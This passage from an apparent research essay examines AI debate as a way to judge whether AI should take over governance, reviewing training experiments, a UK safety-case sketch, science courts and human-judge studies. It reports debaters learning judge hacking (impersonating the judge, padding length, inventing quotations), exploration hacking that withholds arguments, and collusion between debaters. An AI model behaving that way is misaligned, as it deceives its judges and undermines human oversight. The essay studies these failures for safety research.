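The guarantee is that an estimator with computing power not too far above the prover's can compete on average over many questions, so the right side may still lose individual debates. The theory is also still being revised. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models on the complete protocol. They took care to match the rewards to the theory, but still present their results as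 a study of misaligned incentives.

### Training a model to debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained models to debate. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses one AI system's verdicts as the reward for training another.) They used competition mathematics, where they could check who was right. A solver wrote a solution, a critic replied, and a judge read both and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

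For comparison, the researchers trained a solver with no critic. It soon learned judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers included remarks that impersonated the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without one, and then stayed close to its peak. A solver trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small and comes from only four training runs with a critic and three without. The stability probably matters more, because someone training a model on questions with no known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop there.

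In early trials, the critics wrote longer and longer replies until they won nearly every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers got their main result only after limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they expect critics to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restrains them. Even with the limit, critics quibbled over the wording of the problems and used bold type for emphasis. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting down its reasoning, critics invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver answer the critique helped the weakened judge a good deal. The researchers admit that a critic may need more words than the limit allows to explain a subtle mistake. Serious objections to a handover could take many pages, so limits this tight would keep much of the argument out of a hearing.

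Kenton and colleagues also told some solvers to give wrong answers. At first the solvers obeyed, and sometimes gave themselves away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By late in training, the reward had overridden this instruction, and they were about as accurate as the other solvers. This is encouraging, but the researchers call it a relatively mild test. A harmful aim that a model had acquired in its own training might be harder to override than an instruction in a prompt.

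The reward also overrode good instructions. One prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm any correct solution. After training, this critic attacked solutions in the same way as one told to find the strongest evidence against them. The previous section suggested requiring AI advocates to disclose the best evidence against their own case. If their training has rewarded only winning, putting this requirement in their instructions will probably achieve very little, and developers would also have to reward disclosure during training.

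In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned slowly, although the same model learned fairly well to tell right answers from wrong ones when that was its only task. Recognising the right answer therefore seems to be a rather different skill from persuading a weaker judge to accept it.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The solver became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. It condemned correct solutions in strong, emotive language. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed with the solver and then denounced the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer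 reply. As training went on, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The problems were easier than in Kenton's experiment, and the model could solve most of them before training began, so critics may have had few real mistakes to find. This could explain part of the difference in results. Both teams saw critics turn to bluster, which Kenton's team at DeepMind controlled partly by limiting word counts.

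It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from rivalry. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by picking the best of many attempts and found that improving the critic this way added little. If Gould and colleagues are right, a judge mostly benefits from hearing any competent criticism, and the constant-sum reward matters less than Irving and colleagues supposed.

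### Using debate for a single hearing

Bluster does less harm in training than it would in a succession hearing, where the public would hear the speeches. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, that developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic may even lie, as long as the solver learns to give answers that withstand its criticism.

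Training also involves a huge number of debates, so a judge's random mistakes tend to average out. A hearing produces only one verdict, and any reward for winning or penalty for lying comes too late to train the advocate. The promise of prover-estimator debate is limited in the same way, because an estimator that does well across thousands of questions can still lose on the question of who governs.

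The hope that both players will end up telling the truth does not apply to a hearing. Irving and colleagues stress that "no one is forced to lie" in their game, because the players choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. A hearing assigns the sides, so if the motion has a right answer, one advocate has to argue for the wrong one. Both advocates are in the position of the DeepMind critic, which was rewarded for a fixed conclusion whether or not it was true.

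A hearing still offers a more modest benefit, since an able opponent can expose a false figure. The advocates must be evenly matched, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Irving and colleagues would use two copies of the same model, which solves that problem but may create another if the copies share leanings.

According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, debate also gives an accurate signal only if both AI systems compete as hard as they can. They warn that systems which were already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, and they advise training models for debate before relying on them in a live one. Organisers who simply told two general-purpose assistants to argue would be skipping this training, which is supposed to make debate work.

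Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debate without such training and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check rather than summarise. Organisers could instruct human judges to check claims, but they could not confirm that the advocates knew more than the judges about whether succession was wise.

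Even when both advocates are honest and the judges reach the right verdict, the advocates can still choose which truths to tell. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a debater who proves that a bridge is unsafe using evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance was to blame, though nobody had asked the judge to decide the cause.

### The conditions in the UK safety case

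*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out in detail what debate would need to be trustworthy. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an imaginary AI system that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the company regularly resets. Debate trains the system to give correct answers, and the training continues while it works. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques, even for this fairly sheltered use.

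The sketch requires low stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before retraining corrects the system. A binding verdict in favour of full handover is nearly the opposite. A hearing on a small, reversible step, such as letting an AI system run one tax office for two years, would come much closer to meeting the condition, as would an advisory verdict that a parliament could ignore.

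For especially important outputs, Buhl and colleagues would repeat the debate several times and accept a result only if every round supported it. A succession hearing could copy this with new judges each time. If each panel had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a handover, the chance that three panels would all do so would be 0.1%. But if a misleading argument that fooled one panel would also fool the others, the chance would still be close to 10%.

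The game also requires good human input. It can tolerate random mistakes by the judges, but not many systematic ones, such as favouring whatever flatters them. In mathematics, researchers can measure systematic error by comparing verdicts with known answers. They can't do this in a succession hearing, where bias is to be expected because the judges belong to the species that would lose power. Buhl and colleagues suggest that future protocols might let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong, but in a succession hearing that could rule out most of the debate. Experiments with human judges, covered in a later section, give some idea of how large the problem is on easier questions.

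The sketch also requires adequate exploration during training, which means that the models must try the arguments that would win. A model might deliberately avoid some of them so that training never reinforces them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Their example is a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments, to keep humans from learning about them. If the advocate against succession secretly favoured it, the best objections might never come up in training or at the hearing.

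Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out. One suggestion is to keep training one debater while its opponent stays fixed, and see whether the opponent's score falls. A large fall would mean the debater had found winning arguments that earlier training missed. A steady score would be reassuring only if that debater was really trying to find them.

Finally, the sketch covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements. Part of the succession question would fit within that limit, such as whether an AI government would obey a court order to return power. That is a hard question of fact, and debate might help with it. But the sketch does not claim that debate would lead anyone to the right answer on a question of values, such as whether self-government matters for its own sake.

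## Turning the succession question into claims that can be argued and judged

"Should AI succeed humanity?" would be a poor motion, because judges could vote against it for unrelated reasons. One judge might expect AI systems to govern badly. Another might expect them to govern well but think people have not agreed to it, and a third might want to wait twenty years. If all three voted no, a parliament would not know whether better technology, a referendum or more time would change the answer.

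The succession question mixes facts about present AI systems, forecasts of what they would do with power, and judgements about what matters. An audit can establish what an AI system did last year, but it is only weak evidence about how that system's descendants would behave in a century, and no evidence about whether humans have a right to govern themselves even if they do it badly. A broad motion also lets an advocate change the subject when it is losing. For example, if the advocate for succession were asked to show that AI rule would stay benevolent, it could reply that human rule is often cruel, and the judges might not notice that the advocate never defended the forecast.

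### Four narrower issues

Much of the dispute depends on whether the successors would have experiences, whether their values would stay stable, whether humans could undo the succession, and whether people living now consent to it. Evidence can help answer part of each question.

| Issue | A claim that evidence bears on | A judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | The system has the features that a named theory of consciousness requires | How much the successors' welfare counts beside that of humans |
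| Stable values | After retraining and copying, the system still obeys court orders that go against it | Which changes in its values would be improvements |
| Reversibility | Human officials could resume the work within a fixed time | How much risk of permanence is acceptable |
| Consent | Most adults in each affected country approve after hearing both cases | Whether a majority may bind the minority, and who speaks for future generations |

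The organisers need to choose a particular transfer of power before they choose the claims, because an issue can matter more for some transfers than for others. For example, if humans died out and their AI successors felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy the future. But whether an AI system has experiences would have little bearing on whether it should run a tax office.

Experience is also the hardest of the four to investigate, even though it looks like a question of fact, because theories of consciousness disagree about whether a digital system could have experiences at all. The advocates could explain what each theory implies without being able to show which one is right.

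Stability is hard to judge because few people want values that never change. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, wants AI systems to have stable preferences but also to revise their values for good reasons. An advocate could describe almost any change as a revision for good reasons, so the motion should list in advance which changes would count as failures.

### Working down the claim that a step can be undone

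"Humans could take power back" is too vague for an opponent to refute. Suppose a legislature is considering a two-year trial in which an AI system runs the national tax office. A better claim would be that if the legislature ended the trial, human officials would be running the office again within ninety days, even without the AI system's help. The advocate for the trial would need to establish five things.

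1. The law lets parliament end the trial by a simple majority, and no contract could delay this. The judges can read the law and the contracts.
2. Officials can cut the system off from tax records and payments without using software that it controls. Engineers can try it.
3. The office still employs enough people who know how to do the work. Those people can run one district by hand for a month.
4. Officials can read the records without the system. Inspectors can pick 1,000 taxpayers at random and rebuild their accounts. If they succeed every time, the judges can be about 95% confident that no more than 3 accounts in 1,000 are unreadable.
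5. Parliament would actually end the trial if it went badly.

The judges can check the first four with a document or a test, but the fifth is a forecast about politicians. By the second year, rehiring staff might be expensive, and members of parliament might get most of their information about the tax office from the AI system that runs it. Parliament could avoid relying on this forecast by making the trial expire unless members vote to renew it. They might still renew it out of habit, but doing nothing would then return the work to humans.

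The advocate would also have to defend the list itself. When Buhl and colleagues divide a claim in their safety case, they usually require a further claim explaining why the parts are enough to support the whole. They also look for "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the argument. One defeater here would be that the treasury and the pensions office had come to depend on the AI system's forecasts, so that removing it from the tax office would disrupt them too. The opposing advocate would be a good person to look for such gaps, because judges who voted only on the five items could easily miss a sixth.

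Full handover would be harder to undo because humans who had also given up control of the police and the courts might have nobody to enforce a vote to take back power.

### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a similar division of labour for scientific disputes. He argued in 1967 that many public decisions are "mixed", with a scientific part and a moral or political part, as Jurs (2010) recounts in *Science Court*. He wanted a separate procedure for the scientific part, with judges who were not also advocates. The usual alternative was an advisory committee, whose members had often already made up their minds and had little public accountability.

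A presidential task force took up the idea, and its interim report, *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1976), proposed testing it. Expert advocates would argue about disputed facts before judges with scientific training but no involvement in the field. Martin (1977), in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, explains that the court would not recommend policy. Elected officials and other policymakers would receive its findings and decide what to do.

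The full trial never took place. Mazur (1993), a sociologist who helped draft the report, recalls in his memoir *The Science Court* that the leaders of the major American scientific societies had endorsed an experiment by January 1977. Within days Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz did run smaller hearings at universities, on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system.

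Mazur also tested the opening stage of the procedure in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981, *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*). Marino and Becker, who opposed the lines, began with three claims: electric and magnetic fields could affect the human body, fields from the lines were likely to do so, and nobody could show that such effects were harmless. Experts on the other side complained that the claims were vague and untestable. They could refute the first only by proving that no effect of any kind was possible.

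Mazur, acting as referee, passed the criticisms back to Marino and Becker, who rewrote their list. They now claimed that people who lived with the field of a specified line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, blood pressure, short-term memory and other measures. A study could disprove this, although one expert wanted a complete list of measures so that nobody could add more after a negative result. The exchange also corrected Marino and Becker's belief that one of their opponents considered biological effects impossible, as he told Mazur that he did not.

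Advocates debating AI succession may be tempted to make claims that are nearly impossible to refute, such as "AI rule could end in catastrophe" or "nobody has shown that AI would abuse power." A human referee could send each advocate's claims to the other until both agreed on what evidence would count against each claim.

Mazur found that opposing experts disagreed about far fewer facts than anyone had expected, and that nobody had the data to settle the disputes that remained. He concluded that a science court did not need judges, only a list of agreed facts and a shorter list of disputed ones. Such lists would also be useful in a succession hearing, provided the two AI advocates had not agreed on the same mistake. But one reason to keep the judges is that a legislature still has to act when the facts are unknown, and judges can sometimes learn from one side's failure to produce evidence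 it should have, as Shin's result on the burden of proof implies.

Mazur's experience also suggests that one side may refuse to participate. In every trial, the side losing the political fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be pushed. The experts who defended the power lines would not debate, partly because a hearing might lend their critics credibility. If companies and ministries were already leaving more and more decisions to AI, supporters of handover would have little to gain from a hearing. The legislature might have to forbid further transfers of power until one was held.

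### Whether facts and values come apart

Critics of the science court doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the values. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk, a political theorist, says that people cannot debate the science apart from the policy it will serve. She also finds Kantrowitz's version fairly elitist. A 1993 report by Vice President Al Gore dismissed the idea on similar grounds, adding that even defining the problem is often subjective and political.

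Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, replied that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He thought officials who mix the two gain power because they can present their preferences as findings. Mazur gave a more practical answer, that the organisers need to remove only the values on which the two sides disagree, and that this had never been a serious problem in his trials.

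Kantrowitz and Mazur seem right that an imperfect separation is still useful. People who disagree completely about self-government could agree on whether officials can read the tax records. But the trials were small, the people who judged them successful had also run them, and the questions were fairly narrow, such as whether leaked chemicals had made the neighbours ill. In a debate about succession, ordinary words can make a claim depend on disputed values. "An AI government would make fewer mistakes" sounds factual, but judging it requires deciding whether letting people smoke is a mistake. The referee could ask whether two people who accepted the same evidence might still disagree about the claim. If so, the advocates should replace it with a narrower one, such as a forecast of deaths from smoking.

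Gore's point about defining the problem is harder to answer. A hearing about economic growth and life expectancy would probably favour AI rule, and a hearing about consent would probably favour human rule, even if every finding in both were correct. Each side's human supporters should therefore be able to nominate claims, and the legislature should publish the ones it rejects.

The remaining value judgements would go to elected bodies, but AI systems could still help to map the disagreement. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes an experiment in which six AI personas, including a nurse and a disability-rights advocate, debated how to ration ventilators. The researcher ran the debate twice, replacing two of the personas the second time. Both panels chose the same policy by four votes to two, but three of the four personas on both panels changed their votes. The nurse,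 for example, switched after a new legal adviser warned that taking a patient off a ventilator might be unlawful. Each panel ran only once, so some of this could be chance, and the personas sometimes cited studies that did not exist. Still, a hearing with only one advocate on each side could easily miss this kind of variety in views, because people oppose succession for conflicting reasons and a single advocate would have to choose among them.

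### Wei Dai's objection to moral debate

Leaving values to elected bodies does not protect their members from a persuasive AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptocurrency and decision theory, raised this problem in comments on the online version of Buhl and colleagues' safety case. Dai worries that debate would present judges with kinds of questions they had never considered. They might answer in confusion, or a debater might find an unusual argument that overwhelmed their judgement. Philosophy can help people deal with unfamiliar questions, but it is very slow.

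Dai also thinks that human philosophy is path-dependent, meaning that the conclusions people reach depend on which ideas they accepted earlier. People adopt mistaken ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Dai's examples are the split between analytic and continental philosophy and the confident, lasting disagreements among analytic philosophers. Humans may still make progress if left alone, but Dai suspects that the process "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure". An AI system that searched for whatever arguments would win people over would apply this kind of pressure.

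The examples don't fully support the conclusion. Philosophers might disagree because the questions are hard, regardless of the order in which they met the ideas. Organisers could test for path dependence by giving several panels the same arguments in different orders and comparing how far their conclusions differ. The worry about pressure seems stronger. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI does safety research, optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

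Geoffrey Irving, an inventor of AI debate and co-author of the safety case, broadly agreed with Dai's concerns but was more hopeful. He compared judges' moral theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but reliable over a wide range. Physicists could know the range in which they had tested it before anyone had a better theory. Judges might likewise recognise that a moral question lies beyond the cases where they trust their own theories. Debate would then only have to establish that the question was out of range, and the judges would decline to answer it. Irving accepted the drawback that AI systems might know a better theory that humans could not use. The approach would also fail if humans needed the perfect answer to survive competition between AI systems.

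Population ethics gives Irving some support. The two theories described in the first section, one that adds up everyone's welfare and one that counts extra lives only above a threshold, agree when a policy affects the same people either way. They disagree about whether to create vast numbers of new lives. A judge can see this without knowing which theory is right, and an advocate could point out that its opponent's case depends on the question the theories disagree about.

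But Dai had already objected that people can see their theories fail on some questions without being able to tell where those theories work. Slaveholders, for example, were wrong about an ordinary part of daily life, and many of them saw nothing doubtful about it. Irving's method would catch only the limits that judges can see. It would also leave many moral arguments for full handover unanswered.

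In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to allow for blind spots as well. In an idealised version with unlimited computing power, a debater can win only with an argument that would survive even if humans were wrong about some small fraction ε of the questions. Dai asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many of the questions have no answer key.

Martin Soto, a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, replied differently. Soto separates questions whose true answers take a lot of work to find from questions that have no true answer, and puts ethics in the second group, where people can only compare their intuitions and decide what they want. Soto shares the worry that humanity could waste most of the future's value by choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation, but considers this a separate problem from making debate work.

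If Soto is right, participants in a hearing cannot discover whether succession is good, although they can still expose contradictions and correct false beliefs about its consequences. Much of the case for handover would also need a new justification. Bentham's Bulldog expects enormous gains from following the correct moral theory, but if no such theory exists, an AI system cannot be better than humans at finding it. At most, it could be better at working out what particular people would want after reflection, and somebody would have to decide which people to include.

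Path dependence can still do harm if Soto is right. If there is no right answer to return to, whoever controls the order of the arguments may control the result, and nobody could later prove that the judges had gone wrong. Soto's reply explains why debate researchers might set the problem aside, but the organisers of a succession hearing would still have to deal with it.

In a later comment, Dai says that solving such problems seems to require an account of how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Such an account may never exist, and judges who are willing to decide without one need some idea of how sure they should be.

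### How sure the judges should be

The standard of proof should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing succession is worth 0, a right "yes" is worth 10, and a wrong "yes" is worth −90. If *p* is the probability that "yes" is right, the expected value of "yes" is 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 90. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.9, so judges who thought succession 85% likely to be right should still refuse it.

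The option to wait raises the standard further. Suppose that a delay reduces the payoff by 1 but reveals whether handing over power is right, and humanity then does so only if it is. Waiting then has an expected value of 10*p* − 1.

| Probability that "yes" is right | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −40.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

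At 0.95 the judges have met the standard of proof, but waiting is still better than acting at once by 3.5. Acting at once is better only above about 0.989. Permanent refusal is better than waiting only below 0.1, so over most of the range the best verdict is "not yet", which a motion allowing only "yes" or "no" would exclude.

The 0.9 applies to the whole case. If a "yes" required all four of the issues above to come out well, and they were independent, 95% confidence in each would give only 81% overall. The judges would need about 97.4% confidence in each to reach 90%. The issues are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher, but it is hard to say by how much. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate has no good method for combining correlated evidence.

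A defender of early succession would change the payoffs. Bentham's Bulldog's guesses imply that continued human control would achieve less than 1% of the possible value. Suppose the best future is worth 100, human rule is worth 1, and a wrong "yes" leads to a future worth 0. Humanity would then be risking 1 to gain 99, and a "yes" would need only a 0.01 probability of being right. To raise that threshold back to 0.9, a wrong "yes" would have to lead to a future worth −890, perhaps one filled with vast suffering.

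Even with those payoffs, the defender needs a reason to hurry. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would use up only a hundred-millionth of that time. The better argument for haste is that humans might lose the chance through a war or a takeover by worse AI systems. At *p* = 0.95, waiting for the truth would gain only 0.05 on this scale, while a 1% chance of such a disaster during the delay would lose about 0.94. A judge who accepted the payoffs and the risk should act at once. The advocates should therefore argue separately about how dangerous a decade of human control would be, because the answer could matter more than their dispute about moral philosophy.

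Someone who thinks that people have a right to govern themselves would reject this kind of calculation, at least until people had consented. They would say that no benefit is large enough to justify ruling others without their consent, so the legislature would have to make consent a condition of any "yes" instead of adding it to the payoffs.

Waiting is also less valuable if it might not reveal the truth. With the original payoffs and a probability of 0.95, a delay that lowers the payoff by 1 is worthwhile if it has at least a 22% chance of exposing a mistaken "yes". A "not yet" should therefore come with a list of the tests that officials will run during the delay, such as the two-year trial in the tax office. If nobody runs them, waiting is worth 4.0, compared with 5.0 for acting now.

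## How well human judges decide after hearing two AI advocates

If judges should approve a handover only when they are at least 90% sure, they need to be very good at telling a sound case from a merely persuasive one. In three recent experiments, people heard two AI systems argue over a question with a known answer, then chose correctly about 50% to 70% of the time. They were mostly members of the public who spent 15 minutes or less on each question, so a well-prepared panel might do better.

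Earlier experiments mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one assigned answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text, and their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. When nothing was hidden, Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind (2024) found that AI judges did not reliably do better with a debate than alone. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which debate looks best when the debaters can bring out evidence the judge lacks. A succession hearing would have some evidence of this kind, such as an AI company's incident reports, but very little on whether self-government matters for its own sake.

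### Two advocates or one

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know much about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote each turn at the same time so that neither had the advantage of replying second.

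The researchers collected 507 human judgements across several versions of the procedure.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Accuracy rose by 16 points after individual judges read a debate, which is more than chance would easily explain. After consultancy, people became more confident but no more accurate. However, the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. Some of the rise could come from people who had guessed unluckily the first time.

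A separate group, who read debates before discussing them with one another, makes the result more convincing. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before any discussion, though this rise was not significant on its own after correction for the number of tests. Across both groups, 61.3% of judges were right after reading a debate, clearly better than guessing. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

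AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that the stronger models already knew many of the answers and had little to gain. These results give a legislature little support for replacing the human panel with AI judges to save money.

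The questions were fairly simple, and no outside expert checked the statements. The test on related claims also matters for succession, because a panel that heard a case about tax offices might later have to decide one about courts. Judges were 58.4% accurate on that test, again not reliably better than guessing, so it is unclear how much of what they learned carried over.

### Judges who already have an opinion

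Few people would come to a succession hearing with an open mind. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as their subject because people already disagreed strongly about it. They screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, with help from either one or two copies of GPT-4o. The judges could question the AI systems, which had reference sources to cite.

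Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. In consultancy, the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 63.4% to about 56%, while that of sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

The experiment is a weaker test of prior belief than its design suggests. Before hearing any AI, the sceptics in the debates were right 62.0% of the time and the mainstream group 64.2%, so their general views about the pandemic evidently did not determine most of their answers to specific claims. A person's general view of AI might do much more to determine their answer on succession.

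Debate was especially good at keeping judges from abandoning a correct answer. When a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer to mainstream judges who had started with the right one, only 39.5% kept it. Mainstream judges moved from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate had no such advantage in correcting judges who were wrong and very confident. Of these, 33.3% changed to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

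Debate outperforms consultancy partly because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which is fair as a test but a low standard for an adviser. Combining the figures from Rahman's experiment gives judges an accuracy of about 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for the falsehood. If *q* is the share of cases in which the adviser is right, the judges' accuracy would be roughly 37 + 47*q* per cent, which exceeds the 70% achieved with debate when *q* is above about 0.7. So if people had good grounds to think that an AI adviser was right four times in five, they would do better to listen to it alone. Nobody has a record from which to estimate *q* on succession, which is a better reason for hearing two sides than any general superiority of debate.

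Who sits on the panel would matter a great deal. After debates, between 24% and 28% of judges changed their answers, compared with 35% to 38% after consultancies. This steadiness was useful on COVID-19 because most judges had started out right. On succession it could equally preserve a mistake, and an observer could not tell whether it had. The organisers should at least record what each judge thinks beforehand. They would also have to decide whether a fair panel has equal numbers on each side or matches the split in public opinion.

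### Style and speaking order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far presentation alone could change a verdict. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, they had one AI debater accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common weakness in judgement, using anchoring (the tendency to be swayed by what one hears first), fallacies such as false dilemmas, professional-sounding jargon, or length. They varied which side used the style so that they could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

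Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right. On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, so that side would win about 59% of verdicts in an otherwise even contest.

| Style | Estimated shift in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
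| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined result is statistically significant but the separate ones aren't, because only about a quarter of the judges who saw any style saw each particular one. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so an estimate from a quarter as many people has about twice the error. The intervals imply a standard error, the typical size of the random error, of about 2.9 points for the combined estimate and between 5.5 and 5.9 for each style. By convention, an estimate has to be roughly twice its standard error to count as significant. The combined shift is three times its standard error, while the shift for length is just under twice. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the styles worked as a group, but it can't show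 which ones had an effect, and it doesn't show that any of them was harmless.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary speech in these styles. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the biased side and moved none away. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, and finding two reasons more convincing than one is not obviously a mistake. But an advocate trying to win would also test its speeches and keep the ones that worked, and it could adapt them to each judge, which Liu and colleagues did not try.

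Most participants did not notice the biasing style. When asked about it after the verdict, 30% correctly named the side that had used it, and 11% identified the style. Those who correctly named the side had voted for it less often than the others (48% versus 63%). Noticing a biasing style could protect people from it. But because the question came after the verdict, people who had voted against a speaker may have been readier to call that speaker biased.

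Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the advocate accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so only about half of all verdicts were right. But each of the four stories was presented in only one order, and the two in which that advocate spoke first may have been easier, which could explain some or all of the difference. In the law students' experiments of the 1970s, by contrast, the last speaker had more influence. Because the direction of the effect is uncertain, organisers cannot correct for it. They would do better to have the advocates write at the same time or to give half the judges the speeches in reverse order.

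Other weaknesses are also fairly simple to remedy. A word limit deals with length, and a clerk could rewrite jargon in plain English. In his work on systematic human errors, Irving separates those whose location is known, which other measures can hopefully deal with, from those nobody can locate. Researchers chose the four styles because they had already read about them, but a capable AI advocate might find weaknesses that no psychologist has described.

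### Judge hacking and panels

The debaters in the detective experiment used biasing styles because the researchers told them to. Judge hacking can also emerge from training, as it did when the DeepMind critics learned to win with longer replies. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries could reduce this danger.

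Suppose a panel of five judges decides by majority, and each judge is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance is 36.0% for exactly four and 16.8% for all five. The panel is therefore right 83.7% of the time, compared with 70% for each judge alone.

If the judges always make the same mistakes, the other four add nothing and the panel is right only 70% of the time.

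Real panels probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that in one hearing out of five, an advocate finds an argument that exploits a weakness most people share, so each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, while in the other four each judge has an 80% chance. A single judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the panel is right 78.6% of the time. Adding more judges could not raise this much above 80%, because a large panel would almost always be wrong in the hearings where an advocate used such an argument.

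| How the judges go wrong | One judge right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 83.7% |
| Always together | 70% | 70% |
| Shared weakness appears in one hearing in five | 70% | 78.6% |
| Advocate exploits the shared weakness every time | 30% | 16.3% |

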